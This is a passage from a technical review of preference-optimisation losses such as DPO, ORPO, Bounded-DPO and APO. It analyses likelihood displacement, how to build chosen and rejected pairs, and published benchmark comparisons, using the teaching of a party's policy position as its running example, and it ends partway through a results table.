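Training on pairs of similar responses can make a model refuse less often. In one study, the models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. Such a pair gives no information about whether to refuse, and training against the rejected refusal can make refusals less likely in general. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two compliant responses. When they used human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant response, written by a range of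 other models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates no longer fell.

They compared two remedies that keep the original data. The first added an SFT term to the DPO loss, with its weight tuned for the highest refusal rate, and this prevented the drop. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which raised refusal rates by more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusals began to fall again.

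There were about 370 training prompts, so the filtered 5% held fewer than 20 pairs. Training on so little data gives the model less opportunity to go wrong, which would help explain why the rate didn't fall. It wouldn't explain why the rate rose, so the selection must have contributed something. But a result from so few pairs about one behaviour is weak support for discarding 95% of a dataset about dozens of policies.

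When the aim is to teach a position, filtering by the score would also tend to discard pairs that set the target against a close alternative and keep those that set it against an opposed or neutral answer. The discarded pairs are the ones that teach the distinction, and separate evidence supports using pairs that differ as little as possible. The refusal result would be better used to remove pairs in which both responses express the *same* position. Such pairs can easily arise if the rejected response is whatever a candidate from another party wrote, since rival parties sometimes agree. The loss then lowers the probability of a response that states the view the developer wants.

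### Pairs that interfere with one another

Training on many pairs at once can make chosen responses less likely, even if each pair is sound by itself. When Kim and colleagues took one DPO step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, and other responses barely changed. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely.

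Kim and colleagues' theory doesn't predict these falls in probability. Under the theory, a response gains probability when it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the current model predicts, so a response that always wins should always gain. The theory treats each response as separate, and they attribute the falls partly to the similarity between responses, which causes an update for one pair to change the others too. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out others.

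Razin and colleagues work out the effect for one-token responses. How much one pair affects another depends on the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which was positive for every pair of prompts they measured. When it is positive, a second pair lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen response if the second pair rejects that same response. This also happens if the second pair involves two entirely different responses but, on the first prompt, the model already gives the second pair's chosen response a higher probability than its rejected one. Training on the second pair then strengthens that preference on the first prompt too, which takes probability away from the first pair's chosen response.

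The first situation arises in any model that has to speak for several parties. Suppose two prompts ask the same question about schools and differ only in the party's name. The voucher answer is chosen under one name and rejected under the other. The prompts' embeddings are probably similar, so training on each pair works against the other until the model represents the two party names differently enough. Training a separate model for each party would avoid this conflict, but it would require more models and wouldn't avoid conflicts within one party's programme, such as when a party wants more public money for schools and less for roads.

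### Changing the loss

Researchers have proposed several changes to DPO that make the probability of the chosen response, A, less likely to fall. Let *k* be g(A)·g(B) divided by |g(A)|², where B is the rejected response. To first order, DPO lowers the probability of A when *k* exceeds 1. The proposed changes all raise this threshold, either by putting more weight on increasing the probability of A or by putting less weight on decreasing the probability of B.

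The simplest change is to add an SFT term to the loss. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight on a pair is 0.05 at the start, so an SFT term with a weight of 1 pushes up the chosen response's probability 20 times as strongly as DPO does. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that the SFT term then dominates training, because its weight stays the same while DPO's shrinks. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the combined loss drove the chosen responses towards a probability of 100% and moved the model far from its reference. That many passes would make a model memorise its data under almost any SFT loss, so the experiment exaggerates the problem.

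DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when it is needed. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, with *r* as the implicit reward:

L = -log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected) - λ × max(0, -r(chosen)))

DPOP's penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was in the reference model. Below that, the training signal that raises its probability becomes 1 + λ times as strong. Cho and colleagues argue that this stops the probability from falling but doesn't raise it much. In a toy task with four prompts and four responses each, DPOP kept the chosen response from losing probability, but in one case its probability barely changed while responses outside the pair became more probable.

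In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reduce the rejected response's influence by multiplying its implicit reward by a number *f* between 0 and 1. They prove that after one training step, the chosen log-probability differs from its value under DPO by 1 - *f* times a quantity that is positive when the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have a positive inner product. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs in UltraFeedback's test set, using a Llama-3 8B model after SFT. The method usually reduces the reward margin between chosen and rejected responses, so they recommend keeping *f* close to 1.

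They also print two UltraFeedback pairs that show how poor such data can be. In one, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." This pair has no effect in DPO because the gradients cancel, whereas DPO-Shift would treat it as a weak SFT example.

Bounded-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

m × P(rejected) + (1 - m) × P_ref(rejected)

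This mixture can never drop below (1 - m) times the reference probability, so the model gains little by pushing the rejected response down indefinitely. The chosen response also keeps at least a fraction 1 - m of its original probability as long as the loss never rises above its starting value, because the ratio of the chosen probability to the mixture then can't fall below its starting value. At the paper's preferred setting of m = 0.5, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability. The proof covers only a dataset with a single pair, so it doesn't rule out interference between pairs.

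Gate-DPO makes the weakening depend on the state of each pair. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate:

gate = σ(50 × [s - 0.10])

In the main version, *s* is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, which is also ORPO's p. The gate is near one while the rejected response is likely and falls toward zero as that response becomes unlikely. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, with a lower cut-off, so that a few very unlikely tokens are enough to weaken the push.

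The next table gives the first-order threshold for each loss, derived from its formula. With a higher threshold, the rejected gradient must overlap more with the chosen gradient before the chosen response's probability falls.

| Loss | Chosen response falls when *k* exceeds |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| DPO with an SFT term of weight 1 (β = 0.1, start of training) | 21 |
| DPOP, chosen response below its reference probability | 1 + λ |
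| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Bounded-DPO, m = 0.5, start of training | 2 |
| Bounded-DPO, rejected response at a tenth of its reference probability | 11 |
| Gate-DPO, rejected response at 0.40 per token | 1 |
| Gate-DPO, rejected response at 0.05 per token | 13 |

The Gate-DPO rows are the most relevant to close alternatives. Two fluent answers to the same question can both have high token probabilities, especially after SFT on the target. While the close alternative has a probability of 0.40 per token, the gate is fully open and Gate-DPO behaves like plain DPO. The gate limits how far training can push down a response that is already unlikely, but displacement between similar responses can begin well before either becomes unlikely.

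### What the repairs achieved

Mouiche and Bahi compared several of these losses on Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, using 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The figures are changes in log-probability from the SFT model. Cal-DPO is a variant that also pulls the implicit rewards towards a fixed target.

| Loss | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
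| DPO | +14.45 | -11.90 | -27.55 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.86 | -12.20 | -20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | -10.60 | -25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | -0.95 | -7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | -3.02 |
| Gate-DPO (main version) | +8.48 | +1.17 | -1.42 |
| Gate-DPO (percentile version) | +8.90 | +1.30 | -3.86 |

A fall of 11.90 in log-probability makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, although over 100 tokens each token becomes only about 11% less likely on average. Under DPO, the log-probability of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85 at the same time. In a neutral model, those outputs may be non-answers.

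Gate-DPO's smaller margin matters little, since a gain of 8.48 still multiplies the ratio of chosen to rejected probability by nearly 5,000. DPO-Shift's weak result is consistent with its low threshold. It is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' claim that their method largely solves the problem, though they tested larger models. The extended SFT stage didn't prevent the fall in the chosen responses' probability, so that probability is still worth checking after SFT.

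Plain DPO didn't always need correction. Across four models and two datasets, the change in chosen responses under plain DPO ranged from -11.90 to +1.13, and it was only -0.06 for LLaMA-7B on the dialogue data. With the gate, chosen responses rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Judges preferred the gated models' answers to the ungated models' answers in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but this test used only 30 prompts.

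Cho and colleagues measured what happens to performance on benchmarks. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

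Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but only by small margins, and the researchers ran each configuration once. DPOP and the SFT term each did worse than plain DPO in one column. Preventing displacement therefore seems to help at most modestly on general tasks, perhaps because many other wordings of a helpful answer are just as good. Razin and colleagues likewise suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction data. A party's position has fewer acceptable wordings, since changing one clause may turn it into someone else's position.

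### Whether ORPO is at risk

Razin and colleagues didn't test ORPO and list it among the losses for future work. Cho and colleagues trained a model with ORPO but report only its IFEval score (25.81), which doesn't measure whether chosen responses became less likely. The most direct evidence is still the Mistral 7B experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which chosen responses became less likely only at the highest λ, 1.0.

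The first-order condition gives a plausible reason. In the worked ORPO pair, the total pull on the chosen response is 16 times as strong as the push on the rejected one at λ = 0.1, but only 2.7 times as strong at λ = 1. For the chosen response to become less likely, *k* would have to exceed these ratios, where *k* is now measured with the gradients of the average log-probabilities. The calculation doesn't prove that this is what happened in Mistral, because interference between pairs could make chosen responses less likely even when no single pair exceeds its threshold.

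Raising λ helps ORPO suppress a close alternative, but it also makes displacement more likely. A developer who raises it should track the chosen responses' log-probability on held-out questions, and read some of the model's answers if that log-probability starts to fall.

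## What data each method needs and how pairs are built

The losses described so far need different data, and some of it is harder to collect than the rest.

| Method | One training example | SFT stage beforehand | What to collect for a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a target response | None, since this is that stage | Answers that state the position |
| DPO | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response | Usually | Answers that state the position, and answers to the same questions that state another one |
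| ORPO | The same as DPO | Optional | The same as DPO |
| KTO | A prompt, one response and a label (good or bad) | Optional | Answers from anyone, each labelled by whether it states the position |

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that KTO was reported to work well without an SFT stage, while DPO benefits from one. ORPO doesn't require an SFT stage either, although it scored higher after one in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison.

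Target answers take little work to collect where the party has already published them. For other questions, someone who knows the party's programme has to write them. DPO and ORPO also need a second answer to each question, but they need hardly any more labelling than KTO, because a reader can tell from a single answer whether it states the target position. In ordinary preference data, a rater has to compare two responses. Suppose ten people have answered the schooling question, and a reader marks four answers as the target and six as something else. Those ten labels are enough for KTO, and they also give 4 × 6 = 24 preference pairs for DPO or ORPO.

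A language model can label the data cheaply. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* that having GPT-4 judge five million examples would cost $150,000, or three cents each. At that price, 5,000 labels would cost $150. Checking that the judge can tell the target position from its close alternatives probably costs more, because it requires a person who can tell them apart.

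There are four common ways to get a rejected response. Each lets the model lower the loss in a different way without learning the position.

### Real statements from people with other positions

Comments from candidates and text from party websites can serve as ready-made rejected responses. Stammbach and colleagues built their Swiss pairs from such comments. These sources contain arguments that rivals really make, including some a developer wouldn't have thought of.

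But their authors also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the policy. If the target party's candidates write careful paragraphs and their rivals write one-liners, the model can lower the loss just by writing longer answers. It can pick up a tone or a favourite slogan in the same way. These invented pairs answer the schooling question:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good pair | "Yes. The state should pay for vouchers so that poor families can choose a better school." | "Yes. The state should give every school more money so that no family has to look for a better one." |
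| Bad pair | "Yes. I have campaigned for equal opportunities for twenty years, and I am convinced that vouchers for poor families are the fairest way to achieve them." | "More cash for schools. Obviously." |

The bad pair contrasts the right two positions, but length and tone distinguish the answers just as well.

Sometimes the data has no answer to the same question from a rival position. *Relative Preference Optimization* compares a good response to one prompt with a bad response to another, giving more weight to pairs whose prompts have similar meanings. For a position, this could mean comparing an answer about schools with a rival answer about childcare. Because the topics differ too, the model could learn to prefer a topic instead of the position.

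### Minimal revisions of one response

A developer can also build a pair by taking one response and changing only the part that states the position. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their version Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). They sample a response from the model they want to train and use it as the rejected response. A stronger model then minimally revises it to produce the chosen response. The revision keeps most of the original's structure, so length and tone are weaker cues to which response was chosen.

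CLAIR's instructions ask the stronger model to improve clarity, correctness and engagement. A developer teaching a position would have to replace them, or the pairs would teach polish:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good pair | "The state should do more for equal schooling, by giving poor families vouchers." | "The state should do more for equal schooling, by giving every school more money." |
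| Bad pair | "The state should do more for equal schooling, and vouchers for poor families would be a fair and effective start." | "The state should do more for equal schooling, by giving poor families vouchers." |

Even with pairs like the good one, the model may learn to favor the word "vouchers" if it appears in every chosen response and in no rejected one. The model may then recommend vouchers for all families. Adding a few pairs in which the rejected response recommends "vouchers for every family" would prevent this.

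### Outputs of models of different strength

Xu and colleagues built pairs without a judge by always treating the stronger model's response as the preferred one. They collected answers to 52,000 instructions from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, then trained LLaMA-7B with DPO on each pair of models. They compared the results with LLaMA-7B after SFT on ChatGPT's answers.

| Chosen over rejected | How often the chosen model wins | Win rate after DPO |
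|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that training on the most distant pair, GPT-4 over InstructGPT, worked best because that pair had the fewest wrong labels. That can't be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT over InstructGPT had fewer wrong labels than GPT-4 over ChatGPT and still gave worse results. Its chosen responses, which came from ChatGPT, were also weaker than GPT-4's.

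*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five quality levels and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the quality of the chosen response increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%, whichever response was rejected.

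*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that training can succeed even when the chosen response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. A weak chosen response might only be closer to the target position than the rejected one. Training the model to prefer "more money for every school" over "the state should stay out of it" would move it in roughly the right direction, but it would also teach the model "more money for every school", which is a close alternative to the target.

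When the responses in a pair come from models of different strength, a reward model can learn to recognize which model wrote each response instead of judging its quality. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT responses, and it gave a garbled recipe a higher score (34.6) than a coherent one (22.2). They think it had learned superficial differences in wording between the two models.

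Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested labelling by source more directly. For each prompt, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral 7B. They built two datasets from the same pairs, using a reward model to pick the chosen response in one and always choosing Gemma's in the other. The reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so the labels differed only on the remaining pairs. A small Llama model had a win rate of 14.2% before training. DPO on the reward model's labels raised it to 20.0%, while DPO on the source labels lowered it to 10.3%. Gemma used more emojis, and this difference in style showed up in the trained models' answers.

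For a position, labels based on a model's strength can even be backwards:

| | Chosen (stronger model) | Rejected (weaker model) |
|---|---|---|
| Good pair | "Yes. The state should pay for vouchers for pupils from poor families." | "Yes. The state should pay for more teachers at every school." |
| Bad pair | "Great question! More money for every school would give all children a fair start, whatever their background." | "Yes. Vouchers for poor families." |

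A strong model writes better prose, but it knows the party's view only if the prompt or its training data contains it.

### Samples from the model itself, sorted by a judge

If both responses in a pair come from the model in training, it can't use their source to tell which one is preferred. Huang and Goyal found that this helped LLaMA-2-7B, which reached a win rate of 22.4% when they trained it on its own responses, sorted by a reward model, compared with 15.5% to 15.9% on responses from Mistral or Gemma. But for the small Llama model, Gemma's responses worked slightly better than its own (24.6% against 22.8%).

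The remaining shortcut is whatever else the judge likes, such as length or a balanced tone.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good pair | "Yes, the state should help, with vouchers for families who can't afford a good school." | "Yes, the state should help, with more money so that every school is a good one." |
| Bad pair | "There are arguments on both sides. Supporters point to fairness and critics to cost, so the question deserves careful thought." | "There are arguments on both sides." |

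Bad pairs like this are likely when the model starts out neutral. In the Swiss example, A and B each have a probability of 0.10, so five samples include at least one of each only 15% of the time, and twenty samples do so 77% of the time. After one SFT step on A, five samples include both 60% of the time, so a short SFT stage greatly reduces the number of samples needed to collect useful pairs.

Another solution is to put the party's answer in the prompt when sampling the chosen response, then leave it out during training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method for refusals, adopted after comparing human-written refusals with ones the developers' own model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. For a position, this would give a chosen response in the model's usual style.

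Sampling only the rejected response is less promising. Pan and colleagues show that when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are sampled from the current model, DPO with a small β is approximately SFT on the chosen responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiment, the two methods reached win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. Such pairs mostly teach the model to imitate the chosen responses, unless the developer keeps only samples that state a close alternative.

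*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) takes seven samples per prompt, spread from the lowest reward to the highest, and trains a separate model on each of the 21 possible pairings. A developer could replace the rewards with ratings of how near each answer is to the party's position, which could show how close the rejected response should be to the chosen one.

### Whether close pairs help or cause displacement

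Minimal revisions make the two responses more alike, so training on them seems to conflict with the evidence on likelihood displacement. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on this, because they varied both the pairs and the loss.

The CLAIR experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to build four preference datasets. The first paired the model's responses with GPT-4-turbo's CLAIR revisions of them. The second paired two of the model's responses, ranked by GPT-4-turbo, and the third used judged responses from other models. The fourth, called Stronger Preferred, used a response GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch as the chosen one and the model's own response as the rejected one.

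They also introduced a family of losses called anchored preference optimisation (APO), which specify whether each response should become more or less likely. With *r* as DPO's implicit reward, two of them are:

APO-zero: L = -σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

APO-down: L = σ(r(chosen)) - σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected))

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more, and is meant for data in which even the chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes.

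The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model initially scored 41.45%. Word overlap is the number of tokens the two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pairs | Word overlap | SFT on chosen | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.95 | +0.55 | +7.65 | -1.05 |
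| Own samples, judged | 39% | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| Other models' responses, judged | 18% | -1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | +2.45 | -5.00 | -1.70 | -6.50 |

These results are from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run, so they are all higher than the run's average. Averaged over the checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points and CLAIR with DPO lost 1.68.

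GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both the CLAIR and Stronger Preferred datasets, so CLAIR's 9.35-point lead with APO-zero is good evidence that revising the model's own answer helps. Better chosen responses don't explain the lead, because SFT on the chosen responses alone worked better with Stronger Preferred.

But the benefit of CLAIR depended heavily on the loss. With DPO, training on the revised pairs gave a lower score than training on the model's own judged samples. DPO's implicit rewards on held-out pairs were high early in training, like APO-zero's, and low later, like APO-down's. That would fit displacement, although the researchers didn't test whether the fall in rewards caused the lower score.

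APO-zero might handle displacement better than DPO because of its gradients. In APO-zero, the push on each response is proportional to σ(r) × [1 - σ(r)], which is largest when *r* is zero. At the start, both rewards are zero and the two pushes are equal, so the chosen response loses probability under the same condition as in DPO (*k* above 1). Suppose the rewards then fall to -0.5 for the chosen response and -2 for the rejected one. APO-zero then pushes the chosen response up 2.2 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down, so *k* would have to exceed 2.2 for the chosen response to keep falling, while DPO's threshold is still 1. APO-zero therefore resists displacement once it has begun, but doesn't prevent it at the first step.

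Part of the conflict also disappears because CLAIR makes the wording of the paired responses similar, and similar wording predicted displacement poorly compared with the CHES score.

Huang and Goyal add that what matters is how much of the difference between two responses is *wanted*. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), is:

DCRM = [σ(reward difference) - 0.5] / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

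Suppose the reward difference is 2, which makes the numerator 0.38. If the responses are 8 token edits apart and their log-probabilities differ by 3, the score is 0.032. With 80 edits and a log-probability difference of 39, it drops to 0.0032. If both responses state the same position and the reward measures only position, the score is zero no matter how close they are.

A dataset's average DCRM correlated with the improvement after DPO at 0.59, more strongly than any of DCRM's three parts did alone. When the researchers selected LLaMA-2's pairs by DCRM, the win rate was 22.4%. It fell to 14.8% when they left out the reward difference and took the closest pairs. When they left out edit distance instead, it was 24.0%, so word-level closeness added nothing on that benchmark.

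The findings are therefore compatible if close pairs help when the two responses differ in the way the developer wants to teach and the loss also pushes up the probability of the chosen response. ORPO's loss does this through its SFT term, but neither study tested ORPO on revised pairs.

They also didn't test pairs as close as a position may require. CLAIR's pairs shared only 43% of their words, barely more than two independent samples from the same model do. The good pair of revisions about schooling shares 63%, and two long paragraphs that differ in one clause could share over 90%. We don't know whether APO-zero or ORPO would still work with that much overlap, or how to adjust DCRM so that its reward measures a position instead of general quality.

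### From easy pairs to hard ones

One possible compromise is to start with pairs that are easy to tell apart and gradually add close ones. For the schooling question, that would mean training first on pairs of A over the neutral answer C, then adding more and more pairs of A over B.

Xu and colleagues tried this with their three source models. They started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on ChatGPT's answers and steadily changed the mix of pairs over one epoch. All runs used the same number of pairs and steps. The table gives win rates against two SFT models on two sets of prompts.

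| Pairs | AlpacaEval, against SFT on ChatGPT | WizardLM, against SFT on ChatGPT | AlpacaEval, against SFT on GPT-4 | WizardLM, against SFT on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT throughout | 70.4 | 66.2 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Chosen changes from GPT-4 to ChatGPT | 72.5 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| Chosen changes from ChatGPT to GPT-4 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| Rejected changes from InstructGPT to ChatGPT | 67.3 | 75.0 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
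| Rejected changes from ChatGPT to InstructGPT | 70.1 | 72.7 | 56.0 | 49.5 |

The second row supports easy-to-hard ordering, since it beat the easy pairs in every column. But its pairs got harder because the chosen responses got worse, which a developer teaching a position wouldn't want. The fourth row fits that goal better, because the chosen response stays the same while the rejected one becomes more like it. That order beat its reverse in three of the four columns, but it beat the easy pairs in only one, despite the paper's claim of a significant improvement.

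Many of these differences are small. WizardLM has 218 prompts, so chance could easily shift a win rate by three points. Easy-to-hard ordering takes little effort to try, but this 2023 experiment gives little reason to rely on it.

### How much data is enough

The clearest result on data quantity is for the SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven shares of UltraChat, a set of general conversations, from 1% (2,079 records) to 100% (207,865). They then applied each preference loss to each resulting model. With 5% to 10% of the SFT data (about 10,000 to 21,000 records), most losses reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. Below 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the other losses.

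The result suggests that a model needs relatively little practice in answering questions before preference training can work. It doesn't mean that a developer needs only a tenth of a party's statements, because the SFT data taught general conversation and the preference data stayed the same throughout.

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), increasing DPO's data from 5,000 pairs to 15,000 and then 20,000 changed each of three instruction-following scores by less than one point. But the researchers got the extra pairs by sampling more responses, so the result provides little evidence about the value of new questions.

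*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO to teach a small model to write sonnets. On a score that measures overlap with real text, training on 97 pairs improved on the SFT model by 0.19 points, and training on 65 pairs improved on it by 0.28. Training on 325 pairs made from only 65 prompts never improved on it. The paper attributes this to repeating prompts with only slightly different rejected responses.

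Commercial-scale datasets can be much larger. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a dataset of over 100,000 pairs, but it had to cover writing, instruction following and safety. A single party's programme is far narrower, so a few thousand pairs may be enough, though none of these experiments trained a model to take a position.

The number of different questions probably matters more than the number of pairs per question. A developer could check this by adding questions in batches and counting how often the model gives a close alternative on held-out questions. When that count stops falling, more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to help.

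When labels are the main cost, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) suggests generating many responses per prompt and paying people to label only the most informative pairs. When training a position, those would include pairs with an answer that a cheap judge can't classify as stating A or B.

### Why each close alternative probably needs its own pairs

A pair teaches the model how A differs from B, and another wrong answer may share that difference with A. Suppose the schooling question has one more close alternative:

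- **D**: yes, with extra teachers for schools in poor districts.

A and D both help the poor in particular, while B helps everyone. The model therefore has a feature that A and D share and B lacks, in addition to the feature that all three share. If A, B and D start at 0.10 each and C at 0.70, steps of size one give:

| Training from the starting point | A (target) | B (every school) | D (poor districts) | C (neutral) |
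|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| One step on A over B | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| One step on A over B and one on A over D | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Training against B alone makes D more likely, because favouring help for the poor raises the probability of both A and D. If D instead shared something with B that A lacked, the same pairs would make D less likely. A developer usually can't tell in advance which will happen.

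Pan and colleagues' theory points the same way. They prove that with unlimited data, independently drawn chosen and rejected responses, and a model that can adjust every response separately, DPO's best solution is:

P(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × (share of y among chosen / share of y among rejected)^(1/β)

Suppose labelling errors make B 1% of the chosen responses. If B is 50% of the rejected ones, the ratio of its chosen share to its rejected share is 0.02. With β = 0.1, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, which practically eliminates B. If B is 1% of the rejected responses, the ratio is one, and B keeps its original weight relative to other answers with a ratio of one.

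This limits their conclusion that the rejected responses often matter little. They argue that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar models if the sets differ only where chosen responses are rare. But a close alternative is supposed to be rare among the chosen responses, and how often it appears among the rejected ones determines whether DPO removes it.

The same chosen response can be paired with several different rejected ones, so covering more alternatives doesn't require new target answers. To decide which alternatives to cover, a developer can sample answers from the model after the SFT stage and count how often each wrong position appears. The most frequent ones need pairs first.

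## Controlled comparisons of the training methods

After building the pairs, a developer has to choose a loss. Papers that introduce a new loss usually report that it beats older ones, but those results depend heavily on how well the researchers tuned the older losses. ORPO had a large lead over DPO when it appeared in 2024, but most of that lead disappeared when other researchers tuned both.

### ORPO's results in 2024

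Hong and colleagues mainly used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a strong model picks the better of two answers to the same instruction. In version 1, GPT-4 compares the trained model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. In version 2, GPT-4-turbo compares it with GPT-4, so the scores are much lower. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
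|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 48.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 50.63 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.80 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 81.26 | 9.44 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | SFT, then reinforcement learning (by Meta) | 71.34 | 4.96 |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 87.92 | 11.33 |
| Zephyr β (from Mistral 7B) | SFT, then DPO (by another team) | 90.60 | 10.99 |

The gap on Phi-2 is too large to be chance, since the standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are all below 0.8 points. But the baselines look weak. Hong and colleagues couldn't evaluate the outputs of either the SFT or the DPO version of Llama-2. They take this as evidence that ORPO learns faster from limited data. It seems more likely that something went wrong in those runs, because Xu and colleagues had already trained the older LLaMA-7B with SFT and DPO without this problem.

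Zephyr β is a better baseline because its developers chose its settings themselves. ORPO scores 0.34 points higher than Zephyr β on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about one point, but Zephyr β scores higher on AlpacaEval 1. The two models also had different training data.

Hong and colleagues used a reward model to evaluate the smaller OPT models. They trained OPT-1.3B for one epoch to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one, then used it to score two competing models' answers to the test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which ORPO's answer scored higher.

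| Model size | Against DPO, HH-RLHF | Against DPO, UltraFeedback | Against SFT, HH-RLHF | Against SFT, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 41.7 | 48.8 | 84.0 | 73.2 |
| 350M | 49.4 | 50.5 | 82.7 | 80.5 |
| 1.3B | 70.9 | 57.8 | 78.0 | 69.4 |

Hong and colleagues emphasise that ORPO's win rate over DPO rises with model size, but on HH-RLHF its win rate over SFT falls at the same time. At 125M, DPO beat ORPO and ORPO beat SFT by a wide margin, so DPO must have improved a lot on SFT. At 1.3B, ORPO beat both by similar margins, so DPO had probably added little. The trend may therefore be due more to DPO runs working less well in larger models than to ORPO getting better. The judge was also trained on the same dataset as the models it judged, so it would reward any quirk in that dataset, such as a preference for longer answers.

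### Tuning all the losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues aimed to compare eight losses on equal terms. They first released their study in February 2025, and the version described here appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, and APO-zero, Cal-DPO, ASFT and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) are pointwise. NCA uses DPO's implicit reward but scores each response separately.

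The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model went through SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of preference training on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each loss was tested with at least six values of β and, in most cases, four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total, which helps explain why few researchers tune every method in a comparison.

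The search still wasn't perfectly equal across methods. On the 8B model, the stated grid comes to 24 settings for ORPO, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO, all at a single learning rate for SimPO. The more settings a method gets, the more likely one of them is to score well by luck.

### One stage or two

The researchers tested whether ORPO works better after a separate SFT stage. They used UltraFeedback for both stages, so the SFT stage added no new data. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The length-controlled win rate is AlpacaEval 2's win rate corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard is a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

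| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Standard error | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO with its SFT term, from the base model | 14.8 | 0.71 | 8.4 |
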